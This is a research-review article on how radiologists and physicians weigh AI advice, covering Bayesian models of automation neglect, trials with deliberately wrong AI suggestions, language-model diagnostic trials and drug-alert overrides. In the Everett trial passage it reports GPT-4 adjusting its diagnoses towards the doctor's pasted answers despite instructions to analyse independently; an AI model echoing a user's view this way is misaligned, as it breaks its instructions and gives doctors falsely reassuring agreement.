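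### How the radiologists combined the evidence

To explain this pattern, the researchers compared the radiologists with someone who follows Bayes' rule. The rule is simplest when probabilities are written as odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction is how many times more likely that prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent. Multiplying the radiologist's own odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

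With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition, and each piece of evidence can be given a weight:

log(new odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1. In the best-fitting version of the model, the radiologists' b was 0.26 and their d was 0.88. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were entirely new to them, and gave their own judgement nearly full weight.

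Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b being smaller than d, and automation bias as b being larger than d. Their definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one, so a radiologist who follows a wrong prediction may still show automation neglect.

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of airspace opacity, and the AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, her odds should rise to 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights, they rise only to about 0.47, or 32%.

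However, the AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray that the radiologist read. The AI may have given a high probability because of a shadow that she had already taken into account in her 20%. The correct likelihood ratio then measures only what the prediction adds to what she already knew. Suppose it is 1.2. The right odds are 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, or 23%, so her answer of 32% is 9 percentage points too high. If she had ignored the AI, her answer would have been only 3 points too low.

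An overshoot like this can lead to unnecessary follow-up. The participants' recommendations implied that the median participant considered a false alarm half as bad as a missed finding, which makes follow-up worthwhile when the probability of a finding is above one in three. A radiologist who starts at 25% and sees the same prediction will move to about 38% and recommend follow-up. If the correct ratio is 1.2, the probability should be 29%, which is too low to justify it.

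### Why ignoring overlap can do harm

Underweighting the AI's prediction wastes information, but on its own it cannot make decisions worse on average. A radiologist who gives the prediction too little weight still adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but by too little. If this partial adjustment is enough to change her decision, the full adjustment would have changed it too. So whenever the prediction changes her decision, she switches to the one the evidence supports.

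The paper's proof of this assumes that d is exactly 1. With a d of 0.88, the radiologist also pulls her own judgement towards 50%, which alone can make some decisions worse. In the example, her 20% becomes about 23% before she factors in the AI's evidence. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough to 1 and attribute the harm mainly to overlap.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own can adjust her estimate in the wrong direction. The panel found each of the two broad findings in about 15% of cases on average. An AI prediction of 30% is double that, so a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise her probability. But if she has already seen an obvious opacity, she should have expected the AI to predict much more than 30%, so she should lower her probability instead.

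The researchers estimated how often each of these situations arose, using the cases that the same radiologist read both with and without AI.

| What happens if the radiologist ignores overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's evidence points the right way and is not overstated | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| It points the right way but may be overstated | 52.4% | +0.032 |
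| It points the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares, add up to almost exactly zero. The preferred model predicts an increase in error in the last row, as the researchers observed, while a model with underweighting alone predicts an improvement. But in the first row, the preferred model predicts an improvement of only 0.018, about a fifth of what they observed. Random variation between readings may explain part of the difference, since the grouping uses the radiologists' unaided answers.

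The researchers also fitted two models in which radiologists do allow for overlap, and both fitted the data significantly worse. They had not preregistered this part of the analysis. In the model that allows for overlap most fully, b was 0.53, so the radiologists still gave the AI's new evidence only about half the weight they should have. The radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, so the results don't fit another possible explanation, that fear of being sued makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower one.

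The low b might be partly justified, since a radiologist who knows that the AI has looked at the same image has good reason to discount its prediction. Her mistake is to apply a similar discount to every case, which is too large when the AI has picked up something she missed and too small when it repeats what she saw. To do better, she would have to know which of these had happened, and she can't tell from a probability alone.

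### Giving each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists are bad at combining AI predictions with their own evidence, a hospital might do better to leave each case to either the AI or a radiologist working without it. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to calculate the best way to assign cases after the AI has made its prediction. Depending on the prediction, a case can go to the AI alone, to a radiologist who doesn't see the prediction, or to a radiologist who does. The researchers set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and tried a range of values for the harm from a missed finding.

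For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, more cases should go to radiologists, up to 51%, and most of those should be read without the AI. Cases should rarely go to a radiologist with AI because either the AI alone or the radiologist alone usually does better. When the AI predicts with high confidence that a finding is absent, seeing the prediction makes radiologists more accurate, but still less accurate than the AI alone. This fits the break-even rule, since overrides seldom improve accuracy when the AI is seldom wrong. When the AI's prediction is uncertain, radiologists are more accurate if they don't see it.

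The result would be very different if radiologists followed Bayes' rule. As the cost of a missed finding rose above $100, the share of cases assigned to a radiologist with AI would rise sharply. Even at $10,000, 21% of cases would go to the AI alone, because the radiologist would make the same decision and reviewing them would waste her time. The argument for separating the work of radiologists and AI therefore depends on radiologists' mistakes in combining evidence, and training that corrected those mistakes would weaken it.

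The experiment did not test this policy in a hospital. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist has to check a real X-ray for many, and the AI may be confident about one and unsure about another. Radiologists who know that the AI has already handled the easy cases may also read the rest differently. The division of cases also depends on the AI used, which was a 2019 model, and a more accurate one would probably handle a larger share.

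Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the paper, and the physician Eric Topol have argued more broadly for a clear division of roles between AI systems and radiologists, in an editorial announced by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

### Experience and who benefits

In the chest X-ray experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI on the two main findings. A hospital might want to give the AI only to radiologists who benefit from it. Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to identify these radiologists in a secondary analysis of data from 140 of the participants, covering 15 findings.

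In one experiment, years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI predictions, either separately or together. Accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who would benefit either, though radiologists who were more accurate without AI generally remained more accurate with it.

Yu and colleagues found a strong association between lower unaided accuracy and greater benefit from AI when they measured both on the same cases, but it lost statistical significance when they used separate cases. Using the same cases can mislead because a radiologist who misreads several of them by bad luck without AI will probably do better the second time, whatever the AI shows her. She then looks like a weak radiologist whom the AI has helped. Earlier studies that reported larger benefits for weaker radiologists may have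 made this error.

The size of the AI's error mattered more than any measured characteristic of the radiologists. When the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the reference standard on a scale of 0 to 100, seeing it reduced the radiologists' error by an average of 0.7 points. When the prediction was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. Only 371 readings involved AI errors that large, compared with about 176,000 in the most accurate group, but they show that people who give an AI too little weight on average can still be badly misled by it.

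Experience may still matter despite these results. Yu and colleagues measured the net effect of an AI that was usually close to right, so differences in how well radiologists resist its worst errors would barely affect the result. A later replication, also cited by Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that radiologists who judge their own accuracy better benefit more from AI.

### Mammograms with deliberately wrong scores

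Other researchers have planted errors to test directly whether radiologists resist them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists also saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

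| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Given 12 wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist still chose the right category in two or three cases, and a very experienced one in five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

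The researchers did not compare the results with readings done without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, so the experiment can't show that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from about 80% to 20%. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult anyway. The large difference between experienced and inexperienced radiologists on these mammograms is more informative, though it may reflect skill at reading mammograms as well as resistance to advice.

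The figures also can't be applied to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and that the first ten mammograms were used to establish its credibility. After seeing ten correct suggestions, the radiologists had some reason to trust the system, which then gave wrong suggestions in 30% of cases.

### How radiologists can rely too much and too little

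The mammography experiment seems to show over-reliance, but the chest X-ray experiment shows that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Both can be true of the same person, because Dratsch and colleagues studied responses to wrong advice, while the weight b in the chest X-ray model describes the response to all of the AI's predictions, right and wrong.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a healthy patient has a 40% chance of disease, and the AI wrongly favors disease with a likelihood ratio of 6. If she treated the AI's prediction as independent of her own evidence and gave it full weight, she would raise her estimate to 80%. With the weights estimated for the chest X-ray radiologists, she raises it to about 53%. A study that counted only her final answer on this case would record over-reliance, because she moved from "probably healthy" to "probably ill", even though she gave the AI much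 less weight than Bayes' rule would.

Even someone who used an accurate AI perfectly would sometimes follow it into an error, because nobody can know in advance which predictions are wrong. A test of whether people trust an AI too much must therefore also count the times they reject right advice, as the break-even rule does. In the mammography experiment, radiologists gave the wrong category about a fifth of the time even when the AI suggested the correct one. The inexperienced radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions and also rejected some of the right ones. If accuracy with right and wrong suggestions were the same in the second set, which had 28 right and 12 wrong, an inexperienced radiologist would have scored about 25 out of 40. Following every suggestion would have scored 28, and a very experienced radiologist would have scored between 28 and 29.

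The format of the advice may also matter. A radiologist can simply adopt a BI-RADS category but has to decide what to do with a probability of 35%. No experiment described so far compares the two formats with the same radiologists and cases, so these experiments don't show how much of the difference is due to format.

### Newer experiments with wrong AI output

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested ten readers from Britain's National Health Service breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, and tracked their eye movements. Unlike the 2023 mammography study, it had the readers first interpret the mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read them with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas and gives each a score. The study was published in July 2026, and AuntMinnie's news report on it, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence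 reader performance on mammography*, gives results for 60 cases. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, either by marking nothing or by marking the wrong place, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. This is better evidence of harm than the simulated experiment offers, because these were experienced screening readers looking at a real system's mistakes.

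The readers did better with AI, however, on the 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged, where their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. For one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious without AI, and only two did so with it, although the AI had displayed three prompts. The prompts had low scores of 10% and 35%, which may have reassured the readers. Alternatively, the readers may have become generally less willing to recall women in the second round, which would produce both more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. Since every reader did the unaided round first, the design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from such a change.

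The eye-tracking data give some support to the idea that the readers searched less carefully. On the cancers the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze slightly less often with AI than without it (0.44 versus 0.47 times per second) and for slightly less time (0.54 versus 0.56 seconds). These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the drop in sensitivity.

Jessie Gommers and colleagues in the Netherlands found a clearer change in where radiologists looked. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI support spent more time on the areas it flagged and less on the rest of the breast. Gommers presents this as a way for AI to improve screening, and it probably is when the AI has marked the right place, but the same habit would make a cancer in an unmarked area easier to miss. In a 2025 RSNA press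 release, Gommers suggests that the risk from wrong output is relatively low because several studies have found AI as accurate as radiologists at reading mammograms. The British experiment is compatible with this because it shows how much harm a miss can do, but its test set, in which the AI missed 14 of 40 cancers, is weak evidence of how often that happens in a screening clinic.

In a smaller experiment on brain scans, false alarms from AI swayed inexperienced readers the most. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the wall of an artery, in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. The AI raised false alarms on some of the scans. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for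 moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

Very experienced readers resisted false alarms in this experiment, while the experienced British readers did badly when the AI missed a cancer. This may be because a false alarm points to a particular spot, which an expert can examine and recognise as a harmless variation in the anatomy. When the AI misses something, the reader has no such spot to check and must keep searching an image that the AI seems to have cleared. Both studies had so few readers that this is only a plausible explanation.

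*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) asked people in radiography for a diagnosis before and after they saw an AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which areas of the image influenced the AI. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, the rise was similar (13.0 points), but the fall was twice as large (9.6 points). On these figures, the AI would have to be wrong in more than half of cases before its feedback reduced even the students' average accuracy. The figures compare participants only with their own first answers, so they don't show whether participants did better than the AI.

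Heatmaps are supposed to help people judge whether an AI has a good reason for its answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a test of this with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but believable. Each radiologist read the mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, at least a month apart. The heatmaps helped the less experienced readers more, but this could easily be chance because there were only two radiologists at each level of experience. The article also reports a proposal that radiologists record their own impression before they see the AI's, and that training concentrate on cases where the two disagree.

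None of these experiments tests whether radiologists treat a wrong opinion differently because it comes from an AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) comes closer. In double reading, a second reader checks the first reader's opinion of a mammogram, and the study compared cases where the first reader was an AI with cases where it was a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

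This apparent scepticism towards the AI may partly reflect the kind of mistakes each first reader made. The AI found as many cancers as the human first readers but raised more false alarms, which an experienced reader may find easier to dismiss than a colleague's mistakes. The scepticism did not fully offset the AI's extra errors, and final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a human did.

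## Experiments with doctors advised by language models

The radiologists in these experiments had the AI's output on the screen for every scan. A doctor using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has to decide whether to consult it, and its answer depends on what she types. So when a model scores well on its own but helps doctors little, the doctors may have rejected good advice or never received it.

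### A high-scoring model that barely helped

Goh, Gallo and colleagues ran a trial in late 2023 with 50 American physicians, about half of them still in specialist training (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes (written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results). All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The vignettes described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

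For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The findings for and against were worth 12 of the 19 points and the final diagnosis was worth 2, so a score of 76% doesn't mean that a doctor diagnosed 76% of the patients correctly.

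The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it (confidence interval 2 to 30). This estimate is rough because it is based on only 18 answers from the model, three for each case.

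GPT-4 may have given the doctors worse answers than it produced alone, so they did not necessarily ignore excellent advice. The researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4's solo answers, improved it over several attempts and gave the model the full vignette and questions. The doctors wrote their own prompts without training, and 16 of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had previously used such models less than once a month or never.

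A doctor using GPT-4 may misdiagnose a case that the model alone would have diagnosed correctly. She may have asked it only about an odd blood result, or left out an important symptom and received a worse answer. She overrode the model only if it gave her the right diagnosis and she rejected it.

All 22 doctors with surviving chat records used the model. Counting overrides would also require finding the cases where the right diagnosis appeared in the chat and the doctor chose another. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure why doctors failed to benefit from the model's advantage.

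The scoring may also explain part of the gap. A language model can quickly write full lists of findings for and against three diagnoses, while a doctor with about ten minutes per case may know the evidence but not type it all.

GPT-4 helped more in a follow-up trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, in which 92 physicians made decisions about tests and treatment in five cases. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. The review suggests that the results could differ because of the task, the information available, the scoring or how doctors used the model.

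### Doctors trained to use the model

If poor prompting explains the 2024 result, doctors who know how to use a language model should gain more from it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at LUMS, a university in Lahore, and his colleagues ran with doctors in Pakistan from December 2024 to May 2025. All the doctors first received training in AI, including language models. The researchers then gave a randomly chosen half of them access to a model, which a LUMS news item identifies as GPT-4o.

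The 58 doctors who finished had 75 minutes to work through up to six vignettes. Those with the model scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it, and both groups took about the same time per case. But the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

This trial does not measure the effect of the training, because both groups received it. The doctors with AI may have gained more than Goh's because of their training, but they also had a newer model and much more room to improve, since their colleagues without AI scored only 43%.

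In the Pakistan trial, access to the model closed about 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone (27.5 of 39 points, after statistical adjustment), but in Goh's trial it closed about an eighth (2 of 16 points).

### Whether the AI or the doctor goes first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) largely removed the prompting problem. The researchers gave GPT-4 detailed standing instructions for working with a doctor on a diagnosis, and a facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in each case. The AI gave its own analysis, then compared it with the doctor's in a table and commented on each diagnosis. The doctor could question the AI before giving a final answer.

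The researchers used the same vignettes and scoring as Goh's trial, but with 70 other American physicians. In one group, the doctors saw the AI's opinion before forming their own. In the other, they answered the case using ordinary reference sources, pasted in their answers and then saw the AI's opinion. These first answers also served as the baseline for doctors without AI.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
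|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Qazi's trial of trained doctors (means) | 43% | 71% | About 83% |
| Everett and colleagues (means) | 75% | 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second | 87% |

Both groups in the Everett trial did better than the baseline, and neither did significantly worse than the AI alone. When every doctor received a full answer from the model, most of the gap between the doctors and the AI disappeared. This suggests that many of Goh's doctors never obtained the model's best advice, though the comparison is between separate trials. Everett's participants were also more familiar with AI: 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% of Goh's. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, but they had no group using ordinary ChatGPT, so they can't separate the design's effect from the effects of the doctors' experience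 with AI or the help with pasting.

The order made no clear difference to the overall score. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 3 points higher, but the confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. They scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. Showing the AI's opinion first could cause anchoring, in which people stay too close to the first answer they see. If the AI is usually more accurate than the doctor, anchoring will still raise her average score, even if it makes her worse on the cases the AI gets wrong.

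After the doctors in the group that answered first saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nearly all the drops were a single point. Some scores might have changed without the AI, because the doctors had a second look at the case.

The AI also adjusted its answers towards the doctor's, although it had been instructed to analyse the case independently even when the doctor had pasted in her own answers. Everett and colleagues compared the AI's list of diagnoses with the doctor's three initial ones in a random sample of 58 cases. All three appeared on the AI's list in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, but in only 3% of the cases where it had not.

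Doctors are sensibly advised to record their own opinion before consulting an AI, but if a doctor shows her answer to a chatbot, its agreement partly repeats what she told it. She may then become more confident than she should, like the chest X-ray radiologists, who treated the AI's reading of the same image as new evidence. A simple remedy is to record the answer where the AI can't see it.

### Deliberate errors in the advice

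Unlike these trials, a second trial by Qazi and colleagues in 2025 planted errors in the AI's answers. It appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2026, and an earlier version is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, again in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to judge the output critically.

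Each doctor had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group of 22 received the recommendations unchanged. For the other 22, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the vignettes. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in, using a scale similar to the one in the earlier trials.

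| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three vignettes for which both groups received unchanged advice. If the groups did equally well on those, their scores on the other three must have differed by about 28 points to produce the 14-point difference overall. Reading a wrong recommendation probably had an even larger effect, because only about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

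However, the doctors did not always copy the errors. On the same assumption, those in the second group still chose the correct leading diagnosis in about 62% of the vignettes with planted errors, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. If every planted error changed the AI's leading diagnosis, a doctor who accepted all the advice would have been right in at most half of the six cases, well below the group's 76%. But an AI that is wrong half the time is easy to improve on, because by the break-even rule a professional only has to be more likely to override its wrong answers than its right ones.

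No group in this trial worked without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors given flawed advice would have done better alone. In Qazi's first trial, trained doctors without AI scored 42.6%, far below the 73.3% here. The comparison is rough because the doctors were different and the cases may have been too, but even this unreliable advice may have been better than none. The training didn't make the doctors immune to errors. It may have reduced the harm, but testing that would require a comparison with untrained doctors.

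*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) ran the same kind of trial with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. It tested warning signals on 72 doctors who had AI training, and the model's recommendations again contained errors in three of the six vignettes.

### Whether the source of the error matters

In a reply to Qazi's trial of planted errors, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, so "automation bias" may be the wrong explanation. The trial's design doesn't rule this out, because both groups received advice from ChatGPT and only its accuracy differed. *Trust or Verify* (2025), the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, interprets a larger difference in scores between the groups as more automation bias. But a doctor who read the same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note might have made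 the same mistake.

The disagreement is partly about how to define automation bias. The trial clearly found it if the term just means following automated advice that is wrong, but the trial can't show whether doctors followed the advice because a machine gave it. That difference matters for training. Teaching doctors to be suspicious of AI makes sense if they trust machines more than people. If a referral letter would mislead them just as easily, it would be more useful to teach them to check any diagnosis they are given.

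In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 265 physicians in the United States and Canada eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. The group included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants read that it came from an AI called CHEST-AI, and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. The researchers described both advisers as performing at the level of experts. Each physician received six correct suggestions and two wrong ones.

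Wrong advice made doctors much less accurate under either label. Radiologists' accuracy was about 40 percentage points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, and other physicians' accuracy was about 38 points lower. The label made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but this distrust did not show in their diagnoses.

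This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu but doesn't prove that the source never matters. Gaube's estimates are imprecise enough that one label could have roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis compared with the other. The advice was also a short, fixed set of findings and a diagnosis. A chatbot can write a fluent case for a wrong answer and defend it when questioned, which may make its errors more persuasive than those in a colleague's brief note. None of these trials gave doctors the same chatbot-written errors under both labels, which would be a better test for language models.

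Doctors may also receive wrong advice more often from an AI than from a colleague, even if they are equally likely to follow it from either. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually ask a colleague only after reviewing the case themselves. An AI that offers a diagnosis for every patient can mislead doctors in many more cases.

### Are some doctors especially easy to mislead?

Gaube and colleagues also looked for differences between individuals. They called physicians "susceptible" if they accepted both wrong suggestions they received, and "critical" if they rejected both.

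| | Followed both wrong suggestions | Rejected one | Rejected both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 28% | 44% | 28% |
| Internal and emergency physicians | 42% | 41% | 17% |

Chance can produce nearly the same pattern even if there aren't two kinds of doctor. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting any wrong suggestion, 25% would follow both, 50% would reject one and 25% would reject both. The other physicians rejected 38% of wrong suggestions overall, and a similar calculation predicts that about 39% of them would follow both and 14% would reject both. With only two wrong suggestions per person, the experiment can't identify doctors who are consistently gullible. This may also be why no characteristic the researchers measured significantly predicted who was susceptible.

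The type of case did seem to matter. Wrong advice was especially harmful for X-rays with abnormalities in places readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Readers had to search beyond what was in the advice to discover that it was wrong, as with the cancers that AI missed in the mammography experiment.

The scoring probably makes the physicians look better at correcting errors than they were. When the advice was wrong, the researchers counted any disagreement with it as a correct diagnosis, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong.

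### What written cases leave out

A vignette gives the doctor and the AI the same facts. This makes the comparison fair, but it rules out overrides based on something only the doctor knows, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

The AI's score on a vignette also depends on work done by people. In Goh's trial, clinicians had collected and summarised the facts, and the researchers chose cases that were neither too simple nor extremely rare. In practice, the doctor must decide what to ask, which tests to order and which complaints to pursue. Goh and colleagues therefore warn against treating GPT-4's 92% score as support for letting it diagnose patients without a doctor. Everett and colleagues add that language models may have an advantage on vignettes because their training text often includes cases written in this format.

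Participants worked under artificial conditions. Those in Goh's trial had about ten minutes per case and were told to put quality ahead of finishing, while Gaube told participants to expect all eight X-rays to take 10 to 15 minutes. Neither setting resembles a shift in which a doctor handles several patients at once and is interrupted repeatedly, and no patient could come to harm. Real consequences might make doctors check advice more carefully, but tiredness and a full waiting room might make them check it less, so it is hard to say whether these trials exaggerate or understate how often doctors follow wrong advice.

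The planted errors were also far more frequent than a hospital would tolerate. Suppose an error lowers performance by 28 points on the case where it occurs, as calculated from Qazi's trial. The average loss is 14 points if half the cases contain errors, but only 1.4 points if one in twenty does, which a useful AI could easily offset on other cases. This assumes that doctors spot rare errors as often as common ones. But they may become less watchful after a long run of good advice, and a strong model's natural errors may be harder to notice than those researchers insert.

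Two studies from 2026 tested AI advice in conditions closer to practice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study published in September, tested a voice-based AI that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning a simulated patient. The AI could therefore influence the doctor's questions as well as the final diagnosis, and the researchers saw some signs of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable sign in the doctors' notes that they had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

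## How hospital staff respond to alerts and risk scores

Hospital staff usually receive a computer's advice in the middle of other work, often without asking for it, whereas a doctor in a vignette trial has one case in front of her and knows that advice is coming. Much of this advice comes as alerts, which are warnings that the software shows when a patient's record meets some condition. A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to develop a problem, and it usually triggers an alert when it passes a cut-off.

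### From trigger to override

Most drug alerts appear when a doctor enters an order. The software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and age. If it finds a conflict, a warning may block the screen until the doctor responds. She can change the order or override the alert by continuing, and many systems ask for a reason when she overrides it.

A badly chosen trigger can make an alert useless even if its medical content is sound. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several cases, including two in which staff had good reason to override the alert. One alert reminded doctors to check a new patient's home medicines, but it appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it. The other prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they had completed one.

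An alert can also come too late. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had this problem while building an AI safety check. At first, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda changed the software so that the check ran whenever the clinician finished typing in an important field.

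### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false alarms

As in the earlier example of a rare disease, even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when few patients have the condition. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs, is a typical case. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a sepsis score at four American health systems. At the University of Michigan, 4.1% of the hospital visits in the analysis involved sepsis. At a cut-off that gave 60% sensitivity, the specificity was 83%.

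For 10,000 such visits, the arithmetic is:

- 410 patients have sepsis, and the score flags 60% of them, or 246.
- 9,590 patients do not have sepsis, and the score wrongly flags 17% of them, or about 1,630.
- Only 246 of the 1,876 flagged patients, or 13%, have sepsis.

At the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to be about 97.4% for half the flags to be correct. Raising the cut-off would reduce false alarms, but the score would then miss more septic patients than the 164 it already misses.

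These figures count each patient once, but the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient repeatedly. If Michigan's staff responded to every score above the cut-off, they would have to evaluate about 35 such scores to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but a larger share of them would be wrong.

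### How often doctors override drug alerts

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions, and this has changed little in two decades. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one specialist hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. It cites override rates of 88%, 95% and 58% in early studies, and 91%, 94% and 96% in recent ones.

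Doctors respond differently to some kinds of drug alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common anti-inflammatory painkillers from 2020 to 2024. The alerts appeared for patients whose genes make them break down these drugs more slowly. Clinicians accepted 63% of the alerts and overrode 37%. The override rate was 4% in emergency medicine, 52% in family and internal medicine, and 57% in rheumatology.

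When the patient had taken such a painkiller before, clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts (845 of 1,412). The totals imply that they overrode only about 4% of the rest (37 of 949). Clinicians probably overrode some alerts for the same reason as the dose alert in the opening example, because the patient had already tolerated the drug. But they may also have renewed familiar prescriptions without reconsidering them, and tolerating a short course does not make long-term use safe. The counts don't show how common each reason was.

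Expert reviewers can use the patient's notes to judge both the alert and the doctor's response, as Park and colleagues did. The two need separate judgments because a doctor can have a poor reason for overriding an alert that was itself wrong. Reviewers also need to assess harm separately, since many patients who receive a risky prescription are not harmed. Reviewers who know that the patient did badly may judge the decision more harshly.

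### Alert fatigue

Park and colleagues describe alert fatigue as people's tendency to overlook most warnings when they receive too many. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can make overriding alerts a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss warnings that could prevent harm.

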